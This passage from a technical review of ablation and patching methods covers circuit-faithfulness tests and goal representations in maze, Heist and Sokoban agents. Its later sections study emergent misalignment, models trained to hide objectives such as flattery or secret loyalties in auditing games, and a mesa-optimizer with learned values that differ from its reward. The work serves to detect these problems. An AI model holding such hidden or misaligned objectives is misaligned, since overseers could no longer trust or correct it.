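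Layer normalisation probably inflates some of these scores. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales it up more, and a few weak signals towards the right answer become strong enough to produce it. With the normalisation fixed at the intact model's scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale isn't a complete solution, because it made circuits work better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one.

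### How errors can cancel

Another comment on the post suggests a more general cause. When a network has many nodes, a search can get almost any result with a small circuit by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel.

Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of contributions from three components. P contributes 2, Q contributes 3 and R contributes −3, all measured relative to their means, so mean ablation reduces a contribution to 0. The intact logit difference is 2. A search returns a circuit containing only P. The table shows the result of ablating different parts of the circuit's complement, with the loss calculated as if the model had only two possible answers.

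| Ablated | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.13 |
| Q | −1 | 1.31 |
| R | 5 | 0.01 |
| Q and R | 2 | 0.13 |

The usual faithfulness test ablates both Q and R, so the circuit scores 100%. The circuit also passes the necessity test, because ablating P in the full model lowers the logit difference to 0. It even passes the completeness test, because removing P leaves a logit difference of 0 in both the circuit and the full model, and the test never removes Q or R separately. Yet Q and R each change the logit difference by 3, and the model gives the wrong answer without Q.

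Q and R have no combined effect on these prompts, so it may be fair to leave them out of a short explanation if they always cancel. But that explanation would wrongly predict what happens when someone disables Q, or when a new kind of prompt affects Q and R differently.

The same components can also produce a circuit for a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. In a model with only Q and R, the two add up to 0, so the model has no preference. A search that keeps Q and ablates R gets a logit difference of 3 and reports a circuit for the task. This could plausibly explain the result on the nonsense task, where the search had thousands of nodes to choose from. Checking first that the intact model can do the task would catch this error, but not the cancellation in the table.

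### Ablating only part of the complement

The comment proposes testing a circuit by keeping it intact, ablating some of the parts outside it, and leaving the others running normally. If the outside parts don't matter, performance should stay about the same whichever of them are ablated.

The subsets can be random. In the example, ablating Q and R independently with a probability of one half makes each row of the table equally likely, and the average loss is

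(0.13 + 1.31 + 0.01 + 0.13) / 4 = 0.39

This is three times the standard test's loss of 0.13, so the problem is visible. But the average logit difference would still be 2, because the errors of +3 and −3 cancel again, so the researcher needs to average losses or some other measure of mismatch.

The subsets can also be *adversarial*, meaning chosen by a second search for the subset with the highest loss. Here the search would ablate Q and leave R running, which gives a loss of 1.31. The commenter suggests searching by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the choice of ablated parts to raise the loss. Adversarial subsets would also expose the invented circuit that keeps only Q, because leaving R on brings the logit difference back to 0. The commenter, who works on methods for splitting a model's weights into simpler components, says their group switched first to random ablations and later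 to adversarial ones for this reason. The commenter also expects that researchers using this test won't need to fix the layer normalisation.

#### What the stricter test costs

Testing every subset is impractical for most circuits, since even 20 outside parts have about a million subsets. Random sampling finds simple cancellations quickly, but a failure that requires one particular setting of all 20 parts will appear only about once in a million draws. An adversarial search is more likely to find such a case, but it needs many runs of the model for each circuit, and a researcher who uses it during pruning has to repeat it whenever the proposed circuit changes. Gradient ascent can also miss the worst subset, so passing the test doesn't prove that the circuit is complete.

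Ablating random subsets can also be too lenient a test. It leaves about half of the complement running, and that half may produce the answer without the circuit. An adversarial search avoids this problem as long as it can also ablate the whole complement.

But an adversarial search can reject good circuits. If 20 outside parts each add 0.5 to the logit difference on a random half of prompts and subtract 0.5 on the rest, their contributions are noise and roughly cancel. A search that chooses a different subset for every prompt can ablate only the parts that raise the logit difference on that prompt, which lowers a typical logit difference by about 5. The commenter therefore requires the search to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit noise in individual ones.

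Partial ablation still requires a replacement value, and it mixes real signals with replaced ones in combinations the model may never have produced. A search for the highest loss will tend to find combinations that give later layers misleading inputs, so some failures will come from spoofing. Circuits that pass will also tend to be larger. In the example, the researcher would have to add Q and R to the circuit, tripling its size, even though the model gives the same answer on these prompts without them.

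## Ablation tests of goal representations in trained agents

Most of the networks described so far complete text, and researchers score an ablation by its effect on the next word. When a network controls an agent in a game, researchers can also watch where the agent goes and compare its internal representations with the goal visible in its behaviour. They have done this with a few small networks that play simple games.

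### A mouse with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse still went to the cheese, but in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner.

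To study this choice, they looked at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using the distance between the cheese and the corner and the distance between the decision square and the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The longer these distances were, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

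Ablating whatever makes the mouse seek cheese will have different effects in different sets of mazes, because the ablation can't reduce cheese-seeking by much if the mouse would have gone to the corner anyway.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network is convolutional, so most of its layers are stacks of grids, called *channels*, and each grid is a rough map of the maze. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven with high activations at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved too.

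They hypothesized that these channels affect the mouse's behaviour only through the location of the cheese. To test this they used conditional resampling, with the location of the cheese as the feature that has to match:

1. They ran the network on a second maze, with different walls but the cheese in the same place, and saved the activations of the eleven channels.
2. They ran the network on the original maze with the saved activations in those channels.
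3. They checked whether the most likely action at the decision square had changed.
4. They repeated the test with activations from a maze that had its cheese somewhere else.

Over 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere, so the location of the cheese accounts for much of the channels' influence. If it accounted for all of their influence, the action would never have changed when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak effect through other features of the maze.

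The highest figure this test could produce is well below 100%, though nobody has measured it, so the 40% doesn't mean that these channels account for 40% of the mouse's cheese-seeking. A decision square usually offers only two routes, and a new cheese location will often lie along the one the mouse was already taking. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse also tends to ignore a resampled location that is far from the top-right corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

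#### The same test over every square

In an appendix to the paper, Mini and colleagues report a second version of the test, with a control. They resampled the eleven cheese channels in 30 mazes, then did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
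| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These percentages are the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's actions over all the open squares of a maze, whereas the earlier figures of 11% and 40% are how often the most likely action changed at one important square. Most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide, so the average can be small even when an ablation changes an important decision. For example, if a maze has 100 open squares and an ablation completely reverses the mouse's choice at one of them without affecting the others, the average change is only 1%.

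The control supports the hypothesis, because the location of the cheese mattered only when the researchers resampled the cheese channels. But resampling those channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place, which should have changed nothing, still had a larger effect than resampling random channels.

We can turn both tests into a completeness score for the claim that only the location of the cheese matters. Mini and colleagues don't do this. If the change with the cheese elsewhere is the floor and no change counts as 100%, the scores are

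decision squares: (40 − 11) / 40 = 72.5%

all squares: (1.26 − 0.88) / 1.26 = 30%

The network, the channels and the kind of replacement are the same, so most of this difference probably comes from the choice of squares and the measure of change.

The team had published these results earlier in an online post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In the post, Alex Turner, one of the authors, said the figures in the table were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team suggests that they had probably picked channels with a large effect on behaviour, so any disturbance to them would matter more. Consistent with this, resampling only channel 55, the one they studied most, changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with the cheese elsewhere, compared with 0.06% in both cases for a randomly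 chosen channel.

How the researchers drew the replacements may also matter. In the post, all eleven channels take their activations from a single other maze. In the paper's appendix, the researchers seem to draw new mazes for each channel. If so, the cheese channels in the random condition would have marked up to eleven different locations, and their effects could have partly cancelled out.

### What the eleven channels leave out

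Mini and colleagues also showed, without calculating a completeness score, that their explanation was incomplete. They edited the channels to try to send the mouse to a chosen square, then compared the result with what happened when they put real cheese there.

The researchers removed the cheese from the maze and set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position of the target square. They measured the effect with the *normalized path probability*, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step of the shortest path to the target. For a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This mean let them compare targets at different distances.

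In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find.

The 0.695 is an average probability per step, not the share of attempts in which the mouse reaches its target. If each step of a 20-step path had this probability, the mouse would follow the whole path without a detour in only 0.07% of attempts. At 0.647 per step, it would do so in 0.02%, so a small difference in the average can mean a large difference in behaviour.

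Real cheese is a good reference point because it shows how the intact network responds when every mechanism receives the same information. But some of the gap between the edit and real cheese could come from the crudeness of the edit rather than from other channels. Real cheese produces a particular pattern of activations in each channel, whereas the edit puts the same value at one point in all eleven. A fairer test would copy the eleven channels' activations from a run with real cheese on the target square, then compare the mouse's path with its path to real cheese.

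Zero ablation gave much less information. When a member of the team set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's cheese-seeking decreased "reliably but subtly", and its behaviour did not otherwise change. This result alone would understate the channel's influence, because changing one of its activations to a high value often sends the mouse somewhere else. The other channels that track the cheese presumably keep working when channel 55 is at zero.

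### A belief about the cheese or a drive to reach it

A reader of the team's post asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. If so, the motivation would be elsewhere in the network, and editing the channel would mislead the mouse without changing its goal.

The resampling results can't show whether the channels hold a belief about the cheese's location or the location the mouse is trying to reach. On either account, changing what they hold should send the mouse to the wrong place, and a replacement from a maze with its cheese in the same place should have no effect on where the mouse goes. Conditional resampling therefore gives the two accounts equal scores.

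One author replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for any part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place that changes with the cheese's position. Channel 55 is part of the motivation under this definition. The author added that any motivation must consist of simple operations, none of which will look like a motivation by itself. Another reply was that different cheese channels seem to start slightly different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under different conditions.

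The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler operations but saw a practical difference between changing an agent's beliefs and changing its values. When an agent is smart enough to make complicated plans, a researcher who changes one of its beliefs can't reliably predict what it will do. Changing its values might give more dependable control. The author agreed that such editing was unlikely to be practical for very capable AI, and said the team was more interested in how networks come to have motivations.

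A post on Redwood Research's blog avoids the dispute by defining an AI's motivations as a model of its inputs and outputs that helps people predict its decisions. This definition doesn't require the AI to contain separate mechanisms for beliefs and motivations. By this definition, the mouse clearly has a motivation to seek cheese, even if researchers can't locate it in a particular channel by ablation.

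The evidence fits a belief about location somewhat better than a drive. After an edit to channel 55, the mouse sometimes ignores the new location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Something else in the network must therefore affect whether the mouse goes to the marked place.

#### Subtracting the cheese

A related experiment supports the same reading. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference in activations across all 128 channels. They called this difference the *cheese vector* and subtracted it from the activations at every later position of the mouse:

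edited activations = activations − (activations at the start with cheese − activations at the start without cheese)

At the starting square, the result equals the activations for the same maze without cheese, so this is a form of patching from a matched corrupted input. At other squares, the result only approximates those activations.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would head for the cheese at the decision square. The mouse often behaved exactly as if the researchers had removed the cheese, although in a few mazes it did not. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. This would be expected if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a certain spot, because the mouse could already see cheese there. If the vector represented the strength of a drive, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often. The vector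 also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

The vector covers the whole layer, so it doesn't show what the eleven channels do on their own. Random changes of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the network.

#### Channels that encode a direction

Later in the same network, some channels seem to represent the direction the mouse should move. In mazes like those used in training, one channel in the last convolutional layer activates strongly when the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel is often active on the way to the top-right corner instead, and the mouse still goes up.

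Another researcher set this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. This result suggests that the channel works against cheese-seeking, but it presumably helps in the training mazes, where the cheese is always near the top. The test therefore shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but does not show which goal it serves.

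Zero was a reasonable replacement for this channel because its activations are often close to zero. Another channel in the same layer has activations between about 20 and 55. Setting it to zero would give later layers a value they don't normally receive, so the researcher warns against reading much into an experiment that set 16 channels to zero at once.

### An agent for which zero has a meaning

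The maze game has one thing to find. Researchers later trained a smaller convolutional network on Heist, a game in which an agent collects up to three keys and then a gem. Each key opens a lock, and the order is always blue, green, red. They found that the same channels responded to all the items, at a different average level for each.

They also found that strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an item, the activations around that spot rose to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation over the whole map rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

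To test whether the agent uses this pattern, the researchers built a maze with four arms, no locks and one item in each arm. They held the activations at zero in three arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm in every trial. When the researchers shuffled the items, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whatever they contained. Zeroing a region in 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of it.

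These results suggest that zero carries information in this network, although the researchers don't put it that way. In normal play, an activation near zero marks a place where nothing is left to collect, so setting a region to zero makes the agent treat it as such a place. Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing. It differs from the problem that Redwood Research raised about unusual activations, because zero is well within the normal range here and later layers process it as they would in normal play.

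If zeroing these channels everywhere makes the agent stop collecting items, the ablation may have removed its objective, but it may equally have given the agent a false signal that its work was finished.

Mean ablation could have a similar problem. An average over whole games would lie between −12.6 and −0.8, a level normally seen in a partly finished game. Nobody seems to have tried mean ablation here, but the researchers did shift all the activations in a layer by a constant. Without a shift, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it go to the green key 94% of the time, as if it had already collected the blue one. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time, which this account doesn't explain.

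Zero may also have a meaning in channel 55 of the maze network. That channel is positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. The next block of layers begins with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so along that route a channel full of zeros is the same as one that marks no cheese. Zero therefore probably means "no cheese here" in the maze network and "nothing left to do here" in the Heist network. The Heist results come mostly from one saved version of one small network, so it isn't clear how common such coding is.

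### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make a level impossible, and it helps to plan ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent network that plays the game well. A recurrent network carries a memory, called the hidden state, from one move to the next.

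Earlier research had looked for plans with probes, simple classifiers that predict features from a network's activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most probes were accurate, but that changing the activations along the probes' directions usually had little effect on the agent's actions. The main exception was a probe that predicted which way boxes would move.

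Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels. Of the 96 channels in the hidden state, they classed 59 as *path channels*, which mark the future moves of the boxes or the agent. The other 37 include channels for the next action and target locations, and some that the researchers couldn't interpret.

#### Removing the memory of a plan

Setting a path channel to zero would remove both its stored plan and whatever it computes from the current picture of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to remove only the stored plan, so they set the channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel:

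normal: new value = f(current picture, other channels, previous value)

ablated: new value = f(current picture, other channels, 0)

The recomputed activation should be closer than zero to the activations that occurred in training. In other experiments, the researchers replaced parts of the memory with their means at the start of each move. These parts were the hidden state, a second store called the cell state, and the gates that control what the network writes to both.

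| Ablated part | Replacement | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | Zero, then recomputed | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | Zero, then recomputed | 41.3% |
| 37 other channels | Zero, then recomputed | 10.5% |
| Forget gate | Mean | 2.7% |
| Cell state | Mean | 21.3% |
| Whole hidden state, or any one of the other three gates | Mean | 100% |

The comparison between the two sets of 37 channels is the most useful because the number of channels and the replacement are the same. The path channels mattered about four times as much as the other set, which is good evidence that the network's stored plans are mainly in those channels. The 100% in the last row is less specific. It shows that the network can't play without these parts, but losing any basic skill would give the same result.

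This method measures what information the network needs to carry from one move to the next, so the 10.5% doesn't show that the target squares matter little. The 37 channels include those for the targets' locations, and the object of the game is to reach the targets. But the targets are visible on the board at every move, so the network can recompute their locations immediately after the ablation.

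#### Reversing and rewriting a plan

Other experiments replaced activations with values that had a known meaning. When a plan runs into a wall, the path channels become negative there, and the negative values spread back along the path and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues made these values positive without changing their size. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for long-term plan channels and 49% for short-term ones. Setting the values to zero would have removed the signal to turn back without adding a signal to go on, as the positive values did.

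They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action than it had chosen. This worked in 88.1% of cases with the channels for box and agent movements together, and in 99.7% with the channels that pass only the next action to the output. As with late components in denoising, control over behaviour is greatest near the output, where the network has already selected an action.

One experiment came closer to testing what the agent prefers. During training, each move slightly reduced the agent's reward, so it should favour short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partly finished plans into the hidden state, for routes of 13 and 7 squares. The network chose the longer route when both plans had two squares left to complete, but the shorter route when the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter plan had two.

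They conclude that the network prefers whichever plan it finishes first, and that it usually takes short routes only because they are quicker to plan. They also describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning, and say that its learned measure of value differs slightly from its training reward. However, the experiment used one specially built level, and the network chose the longer route because that plan arrived with stronger activations. This could reflect what the agent values, or just a quirk in how it compares plans.

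## Which baseline a claim about an agent's objective needs

A researcher who finds a part of a network that seems to hold an agent's goal might claim any of four things about it:

1. The part carries the goal, so changing what it encodes changes what the agent pursues.
2. The part is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour.
3. The behaviour has no other objective behind it.
4. The part holds the goal itself, as opposed to a skill or a belief that the agent uses to reach it.

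Evidence for one claim may not settle the others. Resampling the mouse's cheese channels supports the first claim. But real cheese steered the mouse better than editing those channels did. The dispute over belief and motivation concerns the fourth claim.

### Matching the test to the claim

There is no published standard for which ablation each claim needs, but the results so far suggest the tests below. A *sibling model* is a version of the agent trained without the objective in question.

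| Claim | What the researcher replaces | Source of the replacement | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the goal | The part | Inputs with a different goal and, as a control, other inputs with the same goal | The agent pursues the new goal, and the control changes nothing |
| Is enough | Everything outside the part | The same input with the goal moved or removed | The agent still pursues the original goal |
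| No other objective | Everything outside the part | Inputs or a sibling model in which the rival objective is absent | The choices match the intact agent's, even where the two objectives disagree |
| Goal, not skill or belief | The part, in a setting that calls for different actions | An input with a different goal | The agent pursues the new goal by means that suit the setting |

The second and third tests use noising because clean activations restored in a corrupted run can leak past the circuit. The third test can rule out only the rival objectives that the researcher has thought of, so no set of tests fully proves that claim.

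Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, ran versions of several of these tests on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model that writes code. Each prompt lists two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and the researchers studied how the model represents the subtask it will do next. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs, when copied from a prompt in one programming language into a prompt in another, made the model start the first prompt's subtask in the second prompt's language.

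To test whether these 122 heads are enough, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked all other heads in layers 20 and above from attending to the description of the next subtask or anything after it in the prompt. This restricted about 93% of the heads in those layers, and the model could still do most of the subtasks. They then restricted the 122 heads instead, letting them attend only to the first token of the prompt. Performance again stayed largely intact and fell sharply only when they restricted a broader set of 250 heads.

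The 122 heads are therefore enough to produce the behaviour as long as the lower layers and all the MLP layers keep running, but the model can also produce it in other ways. A blinded head outputs whatever it reads from the first token, rather than zero or a mean. This probably does less damage than setting the head's output to zero.

The copying between languages is relevant to the fourth claim. When the researchers put the heads' combined output into unfinished code in another language, the model carried out at least part of the original subtask in up to 96% of cases, using different tokens. The heads must therefore encode more than the next few words of code. They could still encode a belief about what the prompt asks for, since the prompt names every subtask. The experiment also can't show what makes the model follow the list, because the model does so in every prompt.

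### Why a high score can miss a fixed objective

An objective that never changes creates a general problem for mean and resample ablation:

1. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference distribution, as Miller and colleagues point out.
2. If an agent has an objective on every input in that distribution and encodes it the same way each time, the activations that encode it don't vary.
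3. After the ablation, the replaced parts therefore still supply the objective to the rest of the network.
4. A circuit that leaves out the objective can then match the intact agent perfectly.

So a high score under mean or resample ablation can't show that an explanation includes the agent's objective. This is an inference from published results, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on an agent. The closest demonstration is the compiled model in which resampling left position information intact.

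The second premise is the easiest to dispute. An agent may pursue different objectives in different situations, as the mouse does, and even if its objective is constant, the strength of the encoding may vary. Mean ablation then preserves an average of the objective, and resampling sometimes inserts the wrong objective.

The premise is more plausible for a general aim than for a particular target. The cheese's location varies between mazes, but a tendency to go wherever the cheese channels point could be the same in all of them. If so, resampling would reveal the parts that locate the cheese but miss the parts that make the mouse go to it.

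Zero ablation avoids this problem by removing constant signals, but it also removes constants that the agent's skills depend on, so a low score doesn't show that the explanation missed a goal. Zero can also be a meaningful value. In the Heist agent, it seems to mark places with nothing left to collect.

A high score under zero ablation would be better evidence that the circuit contains what it needs. Even then, the objective might not be in any activation the researcher could replace. For example, a fixed preference for moving up and right could come from constants in the last layer's weights, which still affect the output whatever the researcher does to earlier activations.

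### An agent that seeks cheese in 90 mazes and the corner in 10

Suppose an agent faces 100 mazes in which it must choose between a piece of cheese and the top-right corner. One part of its network outputs a pull towards the cheese, which is 3 when the cheese is near and 1 when it is far. Another part always outputs a pull of 2 towards the corner. The agent follows the stronger pull. The cheese is near in 90 mazes and far in 10, so the agent chooses the cheese 90 times and the corner 10 times.

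A researcher proposes a circuit that contains the cheese part but not the corner part. The replacement values come from the mazes used in training, where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. The agent didn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner in those mazes, but the corner part still output 2.

| Replacement for the corner part | Pull towards the corner | Cheese choices matched | Corner choices matched | Overall score |
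|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Mean over training mazes | 2 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Resampled from training mazes | 2 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| From the same maze with the corner walled off | 0 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |

When ablation replaces activations with their means over the training mazes, the ablated part still sends the agent to the corner whenever the cheese is far away. The circuit therefore scores 100% even though it omits one of the agent's two objectives.

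The 90% is also misleading, because it only reflects how often the agent happens to choose cheese. If the test set had 99 cheese choices and one corner choice, the same circuit would score 99%. A rule that always predicts "cheese" does equally well, so with that rule as the floor the circuit scores

(90 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0%

The same issue would arise with the real mouse, which usually chose the cheese.

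Now suppose the corner part also outputs a constant that the agent needs to turn at junctions. Zero ablation removes this constant too, so the agent gets stuck in every maze and the score drops to 0%. A researcher might conclude that the circuit has nothing to do with the agent's goals, although it explains 90 of the choices.

### Inputs that differ only in the objective

The last row of the table suggests a better test, which is to take the replacement from an input that differs from the original only in the objective. Walling off the corner removes the pull towards it but presumably leaves the constant for turning, so the circuit still scores 90% in the version where zero ablation gives it 0%.

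When no exact match exists, the researcher can use conditional resampling for a similar purpose. The replacements come from mazes that share whatever the agent's skills depend on, such as the layout around its current position, but in which the corner is out of reach. With either method, the researcher should report a separate score for each objective. In the example, the scores are 100% for cheese and 0% for the corner, which shows that the explanation doesn't account for the corner objective.

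This approach has practical problems. Walling off the corner changes the map as well as the agent's options. A matched pair can also produce no effect even when the network represents the goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example of the latter. It patched activations in the language model GPT-OSS-20B between pairs of navigation runs that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The two runs in each pair had no best action in common, and the model chose correctly in both before patching. Patching a single layer did not change the chosen action in any of 456 runs.

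The study's control was 144 runs in which the right action should have stayed the same, and it did in all of them. This result is less reassuring than it would normally be, because a patch that never changes anything would also pass.

Sen Sharma and colleagues' work on coding goals suggests a possible reason for the null result. They argue that a language model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt instead of carrying one stored goal from token to token. When they changed what the 250 heads read from the task description, during and after the point where the model selects its next subtask, the model did the other prompt's next subtask about 94% of the time. If the navigation model also rereads its goal, it could still read the original goal in another layer after one layer is patched.

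The main weakness of matched inputs is that the researcher must already suspect the rival objective. A researcher who hasn't thought of the corner has no reason to wall it off or to score those ten mazes separately. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) raises a similar objection to activation patching in general, that the researcher must know which behaviours to test.

Looking at individual failures can help. Under zero ablation, all ten of the circuit's errors occur in mazes where the agent goes to the corner, and a researcher who watched them would probably notice this pattern. But this works only if the test set includes mazes where the objectives conflict. In the training mazes, the cheese and the corner are in the same place, so the cheese circuit makes no errors.

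### Replacement activations from a sibling model

A researcher can use a sibling model to remove an objective without finding an input that switches it off. The researcher runs both models on the same input and copies activations from the sibling into the agent. In the worked example, training a sibling with cheese all over the maze would not encourage a pull towards the corner. If the sibling's corner part output 0 but still supplied the constant for turning, the cheese circuit would score 90%.

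*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of replacement as cross-model activation patching and used it to study the skill of remembering which object is in which box. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, and versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the original improved its performance. Since replacement between models can transfer a skill, an effect on behaviour doesn't by itself show that the copied parts hold an objective.

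*Alignment is Localized* (2025) also applied the method, to study which answers a model is more likely to give. It swapped the activations of one layer at a time between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, and measured how each swap changed the relative probability of the answers people preferred.

#### A test on misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) comes closer to removing an unwanted objective. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports.

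For each copy, they estimated a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. They then put each head's fine-tuned output into the base model, one head at a time, and measured how far it moved the base model's activations along that direction. They kept the five heads with the largest effect, three of which were the same in all three copies.

Haseeb and Tahir tested the heads by replacing the heads' outputs with those from the base model on the same text while each fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge rated as coherent but misaligned.

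| Model | Intact | Five selected heads from the base model | Random heads from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The last column averages ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. These heads also came from the base model, so the comparison suggests that the effect is specific to the selected heads. The answers didn't become less coherent. With the floor set at 0%, the five heads account for 41% of the misaligned answers in the medical model, 75% in the finance model and 73% in the sports model.

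The results come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in each condition. Haseeb and Tahir say they haven't established that the circuit is complete or minimal, and the remaining misaligned answers suggest that parts outside it contribute. A head's output in the base model differs partly because its input from earlier layers differs, so the test can't show which weight changes cause the misalignment.

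They included some small checks for unrelated damage. Putting the base model's activations into the medical model's five heads barely affected a fourth copy trained on harmless medical advice. Scores on a 30-question mathematics test changed by at most one question in any model. This is the sort of evidence needed to distinguish an objective from a skill, but it doesn't establish that the harmful answers come from an objective, because a model could also give such answers from habit or by imitating a kind of character.

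The study also set the selected heads to zero on ten other prompts, which reduced the models' preference for prewritten harmful answers much more than zeroing random heads did. But the main experiment measured newly written answers and used only the base model's activations, so the study doesn't show how much the choice between zeros and a sibling model's activations matters.

#### What the sibling must share

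Replacing an agent's activations with those of a sibling model removes only what differs between the two models, much as resampling removes only what differs between inputs. If the base model already had the objective before fine-tuning, copying its activations into the fine-tuned agent leaves that objective in place. If the models also differ in skill, the replacement removes the skill along with the objective. A good sibling therefore needs the same training as the agent except for whatever produced the objective.

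Mixing two models can also create activations that neither would normally produce. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists unusual states and the opening of dormant pathways among the ways patching can mislead. The risk is probably smallest when the sibling is a lightly fine-tuned copy, because its parts still have roughly the same functions.

Suitable siblings may already exist for the maze agent. Mini and colleagues examined more than a dozen other mouse networks, trained with the cheese in different regions, but no one seems to have published an experiment that swaps activations between these agents. If two networks were trained separately, channel 55 in one may have no counterpart in the other. A sibling made by training the original mouse further, with the cheese placed anywhere, would avoid most of this problem.

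### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to hide something, such as an objective, and measure how much a tool helps an auditor to uncover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues as an example. In one technique from that study, also used in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This changes only the prompt, so it isn't an ablation. Identifying an objective also doesn't give a completeness score, because an auditor can name the objective correctly without knowing how much of the model's behaviour it explains or which parts of the model carry it.

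Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questions each model using one extra tool and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied text prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

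Of the tools that use the models' activations, three translate them into words or features and two add a vector to steer the model towards honesty or confession, so none is an ablation. A tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. *Would this change your answer?* adds that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on implanted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

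These models would still be useful for testing the argument about fixed objectives, because the researchers know which behaviour they put in. Someone could propose a circuit that leaves out the hidden behaviour, then score it once with means over the model's own activations and once with activations from the original Llama 3.3 70B. When the behaviour appears in nearly every answer and its encoding hardly varies, the circuit should score higher with means if the argument is right.

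The sibling would need to be chosen carefully. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the behaviour into a small set of added weights, then trained a second set to stop the model from confessing. Removing only the first set may not give a sibling free of the behaviour, because the second set's training data also included examples of it.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a score for an agent's objective only if the report includes:

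- which of the four claims the test is meant to support
- the inputs used for scoring, and how many of them put the suspected objectives in conflict
- the parts replaced, and the direction of patching
- the replacement value, with its reference distribution or sibling model
- the unscaled results for each objective, and the floor
- the uncertainty in each result

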